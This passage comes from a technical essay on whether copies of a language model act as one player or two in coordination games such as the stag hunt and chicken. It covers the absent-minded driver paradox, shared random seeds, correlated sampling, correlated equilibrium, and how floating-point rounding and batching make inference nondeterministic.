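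The theorem requires common payoffs, so it does not directly cover the stag hunt used here, where a mismatch gives one copy 0 and the other 3. The prisoner's dilemma shows why the requirement is necessary. Cooperating is the best policy the two players could share, yet each gains by defecting alone. Emmons and colleagues also prove a version that tolerates small differences. If every payoff is within ε of a common payoff, no player can gain more than 2ε by changing policy alone. In the stag hunt, the closest common payoff for a mismatch is 1.5, so ε is 1.5 and the bound is 3, which is almost no guarantee when payoffs run from 0 to 4.

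The theorem does apply if both copies care about their combined catch, as they might when working for the same person. The common payoff is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they mismatch. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 3 + 5p and hunting hare yields 6 − 3p. Stag is therefore better when p exceeds 0.375, half the threshold for a copy that cares only about its own catch. The mixed equilibrium also moves to 0.375, the lowest point of V, like the 50–50 equilibrium of the taxis that need to be in the same place. A copy that believes its partner hunts stag half the time would hunt hare if it cared only about its own catch, but stag if it cared about the combined catch, without assuming anything about mirrored choice.

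The same difference matters in training. Emmons and colleagues discuss agents that share one set of parameters and learn from pooled experience. Rewarding each copy of a stag hunter with the combined catch raises p from any starting point above 0.375, while rewarding each copy only with its own catch lowers p from any starting point below 0.75. Both methods update one set of weights, so sharing weights does not by itself lead copies to the best shared policy.

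### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists argued about choosing an act versus choosing a policy before language models existed. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home he must take the second exit from the highway, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. He cannot tell the exits apart and will not remember whether he has already passed one, so he needs one rule for both, though he can randomise separately at each. His decisions at the two exits are like those of two copies with the same information and policy but separate random draws.

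Let c be the probability that the driver continues at an exit. His average payoff, calculated at the bar, is 4c(1 − c) + c², or 4c − 3c². Its maximum is 4/3, at c = 2/3, compared with 1 for always continuing and 0 for always exiting.

The trouble starts when he reaches an exit. Under this plan he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so he gives probability 0.6 to being at the first. Suppose he now reconsiders c, and assumes that the new value will govern both this exit and any later one. His average payoff is

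0.6(4c − 3c²) + 0.4(4 − 3c)

which is highest at c = 1/3. He would abandon his plan, although his preferences are the same and he always knew that he would reach an exit. The only plan that survives this kind of review is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 from the bar.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reject the paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit controls only what he does there, and should treat his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he would continue at the other exit with probability 2/3, exiting now yields 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and continuing now yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he gains nothing by changing his plan. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, they say that any decision that is optimal when planning is also optimal when acting.

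A classical game theorist reasons about copies in the same way, and in both problems this reasoning can confirm worse plans as well as the best one. In the stag hunt, it confirms all three equilibria, p = 0, p = 0.75 and p = 1. Wei Dai makes the general point in an online post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, by asking why the driver should not simply work out the best plan again at each exit and carry it out.

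Dai represents the driver as a function that takes a random input and returns "exit" or "continue". The same function runs at both exits. The best function, meaning the one with the highest average payoff over all inputs, returns "exit" for a third of them. This fits a sampled language model closely, since the sampling code also turns a random number into an action. In the stag hunt, the best function returns "stag" for every input.

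Piccione and Rubinstein did not accept that Aumann and colleagues had settled the matter. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver should believe that changing his mind now "is no evidence about future behavior" when he will face identical circumstances later. They also discuss Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to treat the driver as two agents who each take the other's behaviour as given, but doubt that any driver would think of himself this way. That objection is weaker for copies of a language model, which are separate runs, but the question about evidence is stronger because the copies also run the same weights. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning plausible and think that neither is always valid.

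Schwarz's draft paper *The Absentminded Driver* (2008) raises another problem for the answer that treats the other exit as given. If the driver is certain that he would continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, every option at this exit is worth the same to him. He then has no reason to choose 2/3 here, so it is hard to see how he could be certain of 2/3 there. A copy whose partner plays the mixed equilibrium likewise has no reason to hunt stag exactly 75 percent of the time.

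The driver faces a complication that copies do not. Whether he reaches the second exit depends on his own policy, so he has to form a belief about where he is. Schwarz traces the paradox to how the driver forms that belief, and shows that under a different rule the payoff calculated at an exit matches the payoff calculated at the bar, even if the driver treats his choice as fixing what he does at both exits. Two copies in a stag hunt each choose exactly once whatever their policy is, so V(p) needs no such correction. The only question left is whether a copy should treat p as something it sets for both.

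### How temperature weakens mirrored choice

Someone who accepts the shared policy might go further and expect the other copy to take the same action. Independent draws rule this out as a certainty, but a copy's own choice can still be evidence about its partner's if the copy does not know its own policy. Take again the copy that thinks its p is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.05. If it hunts stag, the chance that its partner does too is

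P(partner hunts stag | own stag) = E[p²] / E[p]

where E is the average over the values of p that the copy considers possible. The numerator is the chance that both hunt stag, and the denominator is the chance that this copy does. At T = 1 this gives the earlier figure of 0.905.

If the temperature is raised to T = 2, the copy is still unsure which way its weights lean. The logit gap is either 2.94 or −2.94, so p, the probability of choosing stag, is 0.81 or 0.19. The chance that the other copy chooses stag, given that this one does, falls to 0.70. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence expects four times this chance from stag and 3 from hare, so it chooses stag only when the chance is above 0.75. At T = 2 it chooses hare.

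| Temperature | p if the weights lean to stag | Chance that partner hunts stag, given own stag | Correlation between choices | Expected payoff from stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.99 | 3.98 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.81 | 3.62 |
| 1.67 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 2.78 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 2.25 |

The chance drops below 0.75 near T = 1.67. Evidential reasoning favours stag for this copy below that temperature and hare above it. The weights and the copy's uncertainty about them are the same at every temperature.

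The correlation in the table is

Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

where p̄ is the average of the possible values of p, and Var(p) is their variance. It follows from treating each choice as 1 for stag and 0 for hare. The two draws are independent once p is settled, so the choices vary together only because both depend on the same unknown p. Their covariance is therefore Var(p), and each choice has variance p̄(1 − p̄). At T = 1 this gives 0.2025 / 0.25 = 0.81. As T approaches 0, the possible values of p move to 0 and 1, the correlation approaches 1, and mirrored choice becomes exact. As T rises, both values approach one half and the correlation disappears.

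A high agreement rate does not imply a high correlation. Two copies that know their p is 0.95 agree 90.5 percent of the time, and so do two copies that think it is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.05. The correlation is zero for the first pair, because the variance of p is zero, and 0.81 for the second.

The classical reply is again that a copy that knows p learns nothing from its own draw. Running the prompt a few hundred times and telling the copy the result would remove the correlation at every temperature.

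A defender of the shared-policy view can accept all of this, because the reply concerns what a draw reveals once p is fixed, whereas V(p) compares different values of p. Telling a copy its p assumes an answer to the question the copy was trying to decide.

But this defence requires that a copy can decide p, and it is not clear when it can. When the model answers with one word, the network computes the logits, the operator has already set the temperature, and the copy has no step in which to compare policies. When the model reasons first, its reasoning can change the choice, but each copy samples its own reasoning. One copy may conclude that both should always hunt stag while its partner, having started with a different sentence, concludes the opposite. The policy they share is the overall p, summed over everything either might have written, and neither can determine that sum from its own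 reasoning.

How much this matters depends on the model and the prompt. In the earlier example with ten possible openings, the overall p is 0.42 at T = 1, so a copy that starts with the main argument for stag and assumes that its partner will agree is wrong 58 percent of the time. Answers varied much less in Foster's matching-pennies experiments, where Gemma 4 31B gave the same answer every time on most versions of the prompt. On prompts like those, a copy that expects its partner to reach the same conclusion will almost always be right, because the sampled arguments rarely lead to different actions.

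## The view that shared randomness makes copies act as one

The classical view and the shared-policy view both assume that copies sample independently. They usually do, but only because most software gives each run its own random numbers. If an operator gives two runs the same random numbers, the copies make the same choices, even though their weights, prompt and temperature haven't changed. Another view therefore holds that the weights alone don't determine whether the copies are one player or two, because that depends on how someone runs them.

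If two copies draw independently, the probability of a pair of actions is the product of their separate probabilities. If each copy hunts stag with probability p, no value of p makes both hunt stag half the time and both hunt hare the other half, since p = 0.5 makes all four outcomes equally likely. Lee, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, encounter the same limit when they train teams of agents that act on separate noise. They also study a variant in which all the agents read the same noise when they act, so their actions can correlate without messages.

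### One draw for two copies

Suppose that all the copies share one random number u between 0 and 1, and that each hunts stag if u is below its p. Copies with the same p then all hunt stag with probability p and all hunt hare with probability 1 − p. Higher temperatures make hare more likely, but the copies still all make the same choice. At T = 1, ten copies all hunt stag 95 percent of the time with a shared draw, compared with 60 percent with independent draws.

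Copies with different policies can still disagree on a shared draw. If one copy chooses an option with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, they choose differently only when u falls between the two values, which has probability |p₁ − p₂|. *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019), a survey of how separate parties can produce related random choices, gives this construction for two outcomes. If one copy of the example model runs at T = 1 and another at T = 2, their probabilities of stag are 0.95 and 0.81. They disagree 14 percent of the time on a shared draw and 22 percent of the time on independent draws. No scheme can reduce disagreement below 14 percent, because one copy has to hunt stag 14 percentage points more often than the other.

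A shared draw does almost nothing to make copies agree when their policies are far apart. If the order of the options gives one copy a 0.95 probability of choosing a particular option and the other a 0.05 probability, the copies disagree 90 percent of the time with a shared draw and 90.5 percent with independent draws.

The copies must also divide the interval between 0 and 1 among the tokens in the same order. Suppose the software sorts tokens by probability before it applies the shared random number. A copy that gives stag a probability of 0.51 puts stag first, and a copy that gives it 0.49 puts hare first. If the number is below 0.51, the first copy picks stag and the second picks hare. If it is above 0.51, they pick the reverse, so the two copies never agree. With independent draws they would agree about half the time.

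### Many tokens and slightly different probabilities

The Gumbel-max trick avoids the problem of order because it draws a random number for each token instead of one number that marks a point on a line. Copies can share these numbers, and if their probabilities are also equal, they choose the same token. De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025) use this method in *Waste Not, Want Not* to make a model answer reworded questions more consistently.

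For unequal probabilities, let p(i) be one copy's probability for token i and q(i) the other's. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, give the exact chance that the two pick the same token:

agreement = Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max(p(i)/p(j), q(i)/q(j))

where j runs over the tokens that both copies could pick. The maximum appears because token j must beat each rival in both copies, so its noise has to overcome whichever of the two gaps is larger. With two actions the formula reduces to 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, the same as for a single dart.

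Daliri and colleagues consider a case with three tokens, where one party gives probability one half to each of the first two and the other gives one third to each of the three. Independent draws agree one third of the time, and draws with shared Gumbel noise agree two thirds of the time, the most any method could achieve. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) proves that shared Gumbel noise doesn't always reach the maximum. If the second party instead splits its probability evenly between the second and third tokens, draws with shared noise agree only one third of the time, whereas two parties who compared their probabilities could agree half the time.

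Computer scientists have a general guarantee for this problem, which they call correlated sampling. It uses the total variation distance δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. With two actions, δ is just |p₁ − p₂|. One protocol that meets the guarantee works like this:

1. Lay out a strip of length one for each token, and let each copy shade as much of the strip as its probability for that token, starting from the same end.
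2. Throw a common sequence of darts at the whole row of strips.
3. Let each copy take the token whose strip holds the first dart to land in that copy's own shading.

The regions that both copies shade have total length 1 − δ, and the regions that at least one shades have total length 1 + δ. The copies take the same token if the first dart to hit any shading lands where both have shaded. This happens with probability (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), so the copies disagree with probability at most 2δ/(1 + δ).

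*The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) credits this bound to Holenstein and proves that no protocol can guarantee a smaller one in terms of δ alone. Daliri and colleagues prove that Gumbel sampling does at least as well as the dart protocol for every pair of distributions. The bound does not depend on the size of the vocabulary, so two copies whose probabilities are a distance of 0.01 apart pick different tokens less than 2 percent of the time, even if thousands of tokens are plausible. Copies sampling independently from ten equally likely words would match only one time in ten.

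The two parties can run different models. Daliri and colleagues apply shared noise to speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts a large model's next tokens to save time. Their small model was right nearly as often as under the standard method, in which the two models' probabilities can be compared.

### When one token differs

Copies that share a seed are most likely to give the same answer when they answer in one word. When they reason first, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a single different token changes the probabilities for every later one. If two copies that have written the same text so far have a 0.1 percent chance of differing at the next token, they will match for 500 tokens 61 percent of the time and for 2,000 tokens 14 percent of the time. When the weights and prompts are the same, the source of such small differences depends on the software and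 hardware.

The shared noise becomes much less useful after that point, even if the copies go on to make the same argument. If one copy has added a word, the same sentence falls one place later in its text, where it is sampled with different random numbers. De Mijolla and colleagues identify this weakness in noise tied to position and avoid it by recycling the noise. After each token, their method draws new noise for the token just chosen and rescales the old noise for all the others, so a token favoured by the noise stays favoured until it appears. Each response on its own still follows the model's probabilities exactly.

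They tested this on 300 questions and reworded versions of them, using four open-weight models. Reusing the same noise made the pairs of answers more similar at every temperature above zero, by about as much as halving the temperature would have. Greedy decoding gave the most consistent answers. The study measured how similar the texts were, which is a looser standard than the matching actions two hunters need, because two answers can share most of their words and still end in different actions.

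How often copies agree also depends on which draws they share. In the earlier example with ten possible openings, the opening determines the answer, and p is 0.42 at T = 1. If the copies share only the draw for the final word, they agree about 51 percent of the time, as independent copies would. To agree more often, they have to share the draw for the opening. Foster's models had also mostly settled on an action by the time they answered, so for models like these a shared seed has to cover the reasoning from its first token.

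### A seed as a signal in a game

Robert Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974) introduced a game-theoretic concept for this, the correlated equilibrium. Suppose a device draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only their own part. The pattern of play is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the device's suggestion while the others follow it. A Nash equilibrium in which players randomise separately is the special case where the suggestions are independent.

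*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a software version of the device. Before play, the programmer draws an integer from a random seed that every agent can read. A table maps the integer to one action for each agent, and each agent receives its own action.

Two copies of the stag hunter with a shared seed form a correlated equilibrium for every value of p. If a copy draws stag, its partner also hunts stag, and switching to hare would lower the copy's payoff from 4 to 3. If it draws hare, its partner also hunts hare, and switching to stag would earn it 0. Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) gives the general result that any random mixture of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium. The 5 percent of hare answers at T = 1 are a small mistake under independent draws but not under a shared seed, because neither copy can then gain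 by changing its answer alone.

The equilibrium can hold despite some mismatch between the copies. In the earlier example, the copies run at T = 1 and T = 2 with a shared draw. When the draw gives stag to the copy at T = 1, its partner also hunts stag with probability 0.86, so stag has an expected payoff of 3.42. When the draw gives hare to the copy at T = 2, its partner hunts stag with probability 0.73, so switching to stag would have an expected payoff of 2.93, slightly less than the payoff from hare. Both copies therefore still do best by following the draw.

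Aumann's 1987 paper also reinterprets the probability p. In his account each player makes a definite choice, and the probabilities describe how uncertain the other players are about it. This fits a seeded copy well, because fixing the seed fixes the action, and p = 0.95 describes what someone who doesn't know the seed should expect.

A shared seed adds an outside signal to the game, which *Intrinsic correlation in games* calls the extrinsic route to correlation. On the intrinsic route, the correlation comes from the players' beliefs and needs no signal. The correlation of 0.81 between two copies that did not know their own p was closer to the intrinsic kind, and it vanished once the copies learned p. Correlation from a shared seed remains even if both copies know p exactly.

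### What a shared seed is worth

Take any symmetric game with two actions, and call them stag and hare. Let a player's payoff be a if both hunt stag, b for hunting stag alone, c for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, and d if both hunt hare. With independent draws, each of the two mismatched outcomes has probability p(1 − p). A shared seed removes both of them and adds p(1 − p) to the probability of each matched outcome, while each copy still hunts stag with probability p. Each copy's average payoff therefore changes by

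p(1 − p)(a + d − b − c)

In the stag hunt, the last bracket is 4 + 3 − 0 − 3 = 4, so sharing a seed raises each copy's expected payoff by 4p(1 − p).

| Temperature | p | Average payoff, independent draws | Average payoff, shared seed | Value of the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 3.986 | 3.997 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 3.759 | 3.950 | 0.191 |
| 2 | 0.813 | 3.205 | 3.813 | 0.608 |
| 4 | 0.676 | 2.800 | 3.676 | 0.876 |

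The value is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 1, and falls to zero when the model always gives the same answer. Gemma 4 31B never varied its answer on most of Foster's prompts, so a shared seed would add almost nothing there. If the copies share only some of their randomness, the gain is proportional to the correlation between their choices.

A shared seed helps more in larger groups. If all ten copies must hunt the stag to catch it, independent copies at T = 1 earn 2.54 each on average, less than the 3 they would get by always taking hares. With a shared seed they earn 3.95.

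With a shared seed the average payoff is 3 + p, so choosing stag with any probability p above zero is better on average than always choosing hare. The threshold of 0.75 disappears, and so does the dip in V(p) at 0.375. If the copies also shared their draws during training, every copy that sampled stag would earn 4 and every copy that sampled hare would earn 3, so rewarding each copy only for its own catch would raise p from any starting point, even one below 0.75.

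### Chicken

The bracket a + d − b − c can also be negative. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. With the payoffs in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, each gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. With swerve in place of stag, the bracket is 6 + 0 − 2 − 7 = −3, so a common draw lowers each driver's expected payoff by 3p(1 − p).

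In the mixed equilibrium of this game, each driver swerves two thirds of the time and earns 4.67 on average. Two copies with that policy and a shared seed would average only 4, because they would crash a third of the time. They would not be in equilibrium either, because whenever both draw "swerve", either copy could earn 7 instead of 6 by going straight.

A different signal does help. It tells both drivers to swerve with probability one half, only the first with probability one quarter, and only the second with probability one quarter. If the other driver obeys, a driver told to go straight gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. For a driver told to swerve, there is a two-thirds chance that the other will swerve too. Obeying is then worth ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 2 = 4.67, and going straight is worth ⅔ × 7 = 4.67, so the driver has no reason to disobey. The drivers' combined payoff averages 10.5, compared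 with 9.333 in the mixed equilibrium and 9 when one driver always gives way. No correlated equilibrium of this game does better.

This works only if each driver learns only part of the draw. A driver who could see that both had been told to swerve would go straight. Aumann's 1974 paper contains a device that works the same way, which Forges and Ray (2024) describe in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*. The device picks A, B or C with equal probability. One player learns only whether A came up, and the other learns only whether C did. In a game with the same payoffs plus one further action, each player then earns 5, more than in any Nash equilibrium. Two copies with the same prompt and the same seed cannot use either device, because both would read the same entry in the table, so each copy also needs to be told which driver it is.

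### Agreement on hare

Sharing a seed makes the stag hunters choose the same action, but that action may be hare. If a model chooses stag with probability p = 0.05, copies that share a seed all hunt hare 95 percent of the time. Greedy decoding also makes the copies agree, but they always choose the more probable action, even when the model leans only slightly towards it. The table shows two copies of a model that leans slightly towards hare, with p = 0.45 at T = 1.

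| How the copies run | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | Mismatch | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.46 |
| Shared seed | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 3.45 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If p were 0.55 instead, greedy decoding would earn 4 and the shared seed 3.55. The logit gap is about −0.2 in one case and 0.2 in the other, and a change in the wording or the order of the options could easily shift it from one to the other. When an operator runs a thousand greedy copies on the same prompt, a shift of that size determines whether all of them hunt stag or none do.

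A seed that never changes has a similar effect. The figure of 3.45 is an average over many draws of u, but if the operator uses one seed for every game and the same prompt always comes first, u is the same in every game. A draw of 0.97 would then make the example model hunt hare in every game at T = 1, although its policy favours stag by 19 to 1. An operator can fix the seed by accident, because vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, sets its seed to 0 by default. The default is meant to make separate runs consistent even above temperature zero. An operator could try seeds until one made the copies hunt stag, but telling them to do so would be easier.

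### Whether the copies know about the seed

If the model answers in one word and the prompt does not mention the seed, the operator can share the seed without telling the copies, and their play will still match. Whether a copy knows about the seed starts to matter when it reasons about its partner before answering. A copy that knows its policy would give p = 0.68 at T = 4, but wrongly assumes independent draws, values stag at 4 × 0.68, or about 2.70. It therefore prefers hare, although its partner would have matched its choice of stag. In a group of ten at T = 1, the same mistake puts the value of stag at 2.52. The copies may therefore all reason their way to hare, and they will do so together because they share a seed.

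Suppose the operator does tell them. Each copy can now expect its partner to write the same reasoning token by token and reach the same answer. Which option it should choose still depends on its decision theory. An evidential reasoner compares the two matched outcomes, 4 for stag and 3 for hare, and hunts stag. A causal reasoner wants to match a partner whose choice it cannot affect, and learns only that the partner will do whatever it does itself. This supports whichever option it already expects to choose.

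The two theories disagree completely about the prisoner's dilemma. Aumann's 1987 paper notes that a player told to cooperate by a signal always gains by defecting, so the signal cannot sustain cooperation between players who reason causally.

Telling copies that they share a seed when they do not is risky. In a group of ten at T = 1, a copy that believes the announcement values stag at 4 when it is worth only 2.52, so it chooses stag when hare would be better.

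The operator can also print the random number in the prompt. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a group task in which agents chose whether to take part. In all 768 answers from models given a private random number, the model took part exactly when the number was below the target rate of one third. A copy that sees the number can reason about it and may ignore it. In the stag hunt, copies that can coordinate on a rule for using the number would do even better with the rule "always hunt stag".

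Often only some copies share a seed, for instance because they run on different servers. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) studies a game in which three teammates each call heads or tails. They win if all three calls match that of an opponent who knows their strategy but not their random numbers. The team can guarantee a win rate of 1/8 if each teammate uses separate randomness, and 1/2 if all three share one source. If each pair shares a source that the third teammate can't see, the best guaranteed rate is about 0.278, slightly more than the 1/4 possible when only one pair shares a source.

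The stag hunt is simpler because the copies do not need to hide their choice. The chance that they all hunt stag is multiplied by p for each separate source of randomness. Ten copies spread over two servers, with one seed per server, all hunt stag 90 percent of the time at T = 1.

Copies that work for different people may have no common operator to hand out a seed. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a way for programs that can read one another's code to generate a shared seed. Each owner puts a random string of bits into their own program, and the programs combine the strings with the XOR operation, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. If at least one owner chooses a string uniformly at random and independently of the others, the result is uniformly random, so the other owners cannot bias it. Each program must be able to read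 the others' strings, which two copies of a language model with no channel between them cannot do unless someone puts the strings into both prompts.

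## Do equal seeds or temperature zero give equal outputs?

The argument for treating seeded copies as one player assumes that both compute the same probabilities before they draw. Greedy decoding requires only that the same token has the highest probability in both copies. Equal weights and equal prompts would guarantee both conditions if computers did exact arithmetic. But computers round, and on ordinary servers two runs of the same prompt often round differently, so two copies can write different texts even at temperature zero.

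### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Each addition rounds its result to fit, so the order of additions can change the total. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format so coarse that the next number above 1 is about 1.0078.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which BF16 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which BF16 rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

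Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals. A network computes each logit from many such sums, so its logits depend slightly on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers.

### Why a busy server changes the answer

Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to the order in which parallel threads run on a graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines quote this explanation and argue that it misses the main cause. They multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. They say the computation that turns a prompt into logits normally has no step whose result depends on which thread finishes first.

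Thinking Machines attributes the differences between outputs at temperature zero to changes in server load from other customers. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The kernels, small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, divide long sums among processor cores in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. Dividing a sum differently changes the order of addition, and so the rounding. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose individual terms were as large as a million. The difference was the same on every repetition.

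Such a kernel lacks batch invariance, meaning that a request's result can depend on how many other requests are processed with it. The server as a whole is still deterministic, since the same full set of requests would give the same outputs. But one customer's prompt is only part of that set, and a copy of the model has no information about the other requests.

In most matrix libraries, a request's position in its batch does not affect the result. Two copies that stayed together in every batch, with their texts cut into the same pieces, should therefore usually compute the same numbers. An operator running both copies could try to arrange this, but customers of a commercial service can't control the batches.

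### The Feynman experiment

In September 2025 Thinking Machines measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. They sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times, so two completions picked at random would have been identical less than 8 percent of the time.

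All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Two completions chosen at random therefore had a 98.4 percent chance of agreeing at this first split, and most of the 80 variants came from later splits.

Thinking Machines then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest part was attention, the operation that relates each token to the tokens before it. Ordinary software might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 for four cores, then use a different number of pieces when the load changes. The new version always uses pieces of 256 tokens, with a shorter one at the end. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

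### The cost in speed

Fixing the order of addition slows the software, because it can no longer pick the fastest way to divide the work. Thinking Machines timed the smaller Qwen3-8B on 1,000 requests with short answers. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with better attention code took 42.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how SGLang, another open-source serving program, adopted the same kernels. The resulting deterministic mode was 34 percent slower on average with the two faster attention libraries, and up to 55 percent slower with a third. In tests of 50 trials each, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. LMSYS recommend the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducible research. When they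 wrote, it did not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. It also guaranteed equal results only when a model ran on one or two GPUs.

SGLang also accepts a seed with each request and uses a hash function to derive its Gumbel noise from that seed. With deterministic mode on, an operator can therefore give two copies the same noise at any temperature by sending both the same seed.

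*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference in general, on the ground that variation between runs is part of how these models work. It gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, where a small numerical change switches the greedy choice from "eggs" to "butter". A deterministic server would print the same ingredient every time, which is fine for two copies that only need to match.

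### How rounding differences grow in long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues tested greedy decoding on four small models under twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Two of the models write out long reasoning before they answer. The table gives results on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The spread is the standard deviation across the twelve configurations, in percentage points for accuracy and tokens for length.

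| Model | Accuracy spread, BF16 | Accuracy spread, FP16 | Accuracy spread, FP32 | Length spread, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 keeps three more binary digits of precision. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others up to 2,048, so the reasoning models' texts had many more chances to diverge. Yuan and colleagues also found that a reasoning model's two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities, so a tiny error can reverse their order and make the texts diverge.

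FP32 was nearly stable, but the first model's accuracy on a set of easy coding tasks still varied by 0.37 points. Yuan and colleagues suggest a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS lists the study under a later title, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

### What one rounding step does to a stag hunter

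One of their examples shows how large the error can be. Where two answers diverged, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the second run both had almost exactly 46.6 percent, and the model chose "have". The logit gap between the two words fell from 0.125 to nearly zero. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so if the logits lay in that range, a single rounding step would explain the whole change.

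Suppose the stag hunter's logits lie there too. Its gap of 2.94 then can't be represented, and the nearest values that can are 2.875 and 3. If rounding gives one copy a gap of 2.875 and its partner a gap of 3, their probabilities of stag at T = 1 are 0.947 and 0.953. The table compares this pair with two copies of an almost undecided model, where both logits have moved by a step and the copies' gaps have opposite signs.

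| Logit gaps of the two copies | Mismatch, independent draws | Mismatch, shared seed | Mismatch, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.875 and 3 | 9.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| −0.125 and 0.125 | 50.2% | 6.2% | 100% |

Greedy decoding is the safest method when the model has a clear preference, because no plausible rounding error can reverse that preference. It is the worst of the three methods when the model is nearly undecided, since the copies then always choose differently. With a shared seed, agreement declines more gradually. The pair with gaps of 2.875 and 3 remains in correlated equilibrium. When the copy with the smaller gap draws hare, its partner also draws hare about 89 percent of the time, so switching to stag would earn about 0.44 instead of 3.

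Truncation can enlarge the effect. With top-p fixed at 0.95, the copy whose probability of stag is 0.947 can still sample hare, while the copy at 0.953 always hunts stag. On a shared draw, the two copies mismatch 5.3 percent of the time, almost nine times as often as without truncation.

### Running the same seed on known hardware

Operators who control the hardware and software can remove most of these errors. *EigenAI* (2026) describes an inference service with a fixed-seed generator and a fixed order of processing. Two separate machines with H100 GPUs ran a benchmark of 1,000 prompts. Over 10,000 runs, a digital fingerprint of the prompt, logits and tokens always matched. Logits from an older GPU, the A100, differed from the H100's by about 10⁻⁷. When two copies choose between two actions using the same random draw, an error that small causes a mismatch at most once in about 40 million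 games.

*EigenAI* also records the seed in a receipt, so a customer can later rerun the request with that seed and compare the outputs. If two hunters have owners who do not trust each other, the owners could use these receipts to confirm that both copies drew from the agreed numbers. They could do so only after the hunt, and an exact check would require the same type of GPU.

*DiFR* (2025) addresses the harder case where the checker expects some rounding differences even from an honest provider. A verifier replays the provider's output with the same seed and the same Gumbel noise, and scores how far each token departs from the one it would have sampled. For Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a provider that used the wrong seed, raised the temperature to 1.1, or compressed the model to 4 bits. The method can only work if a wrong seed changes the tokens more than rounding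 does, which is encouraging for shared randomness. But checking is easier than coordination, because the verifier scores tokens one at a time, whereas two copies that differ at one token continue from different texts.

### What serving software and providers allow

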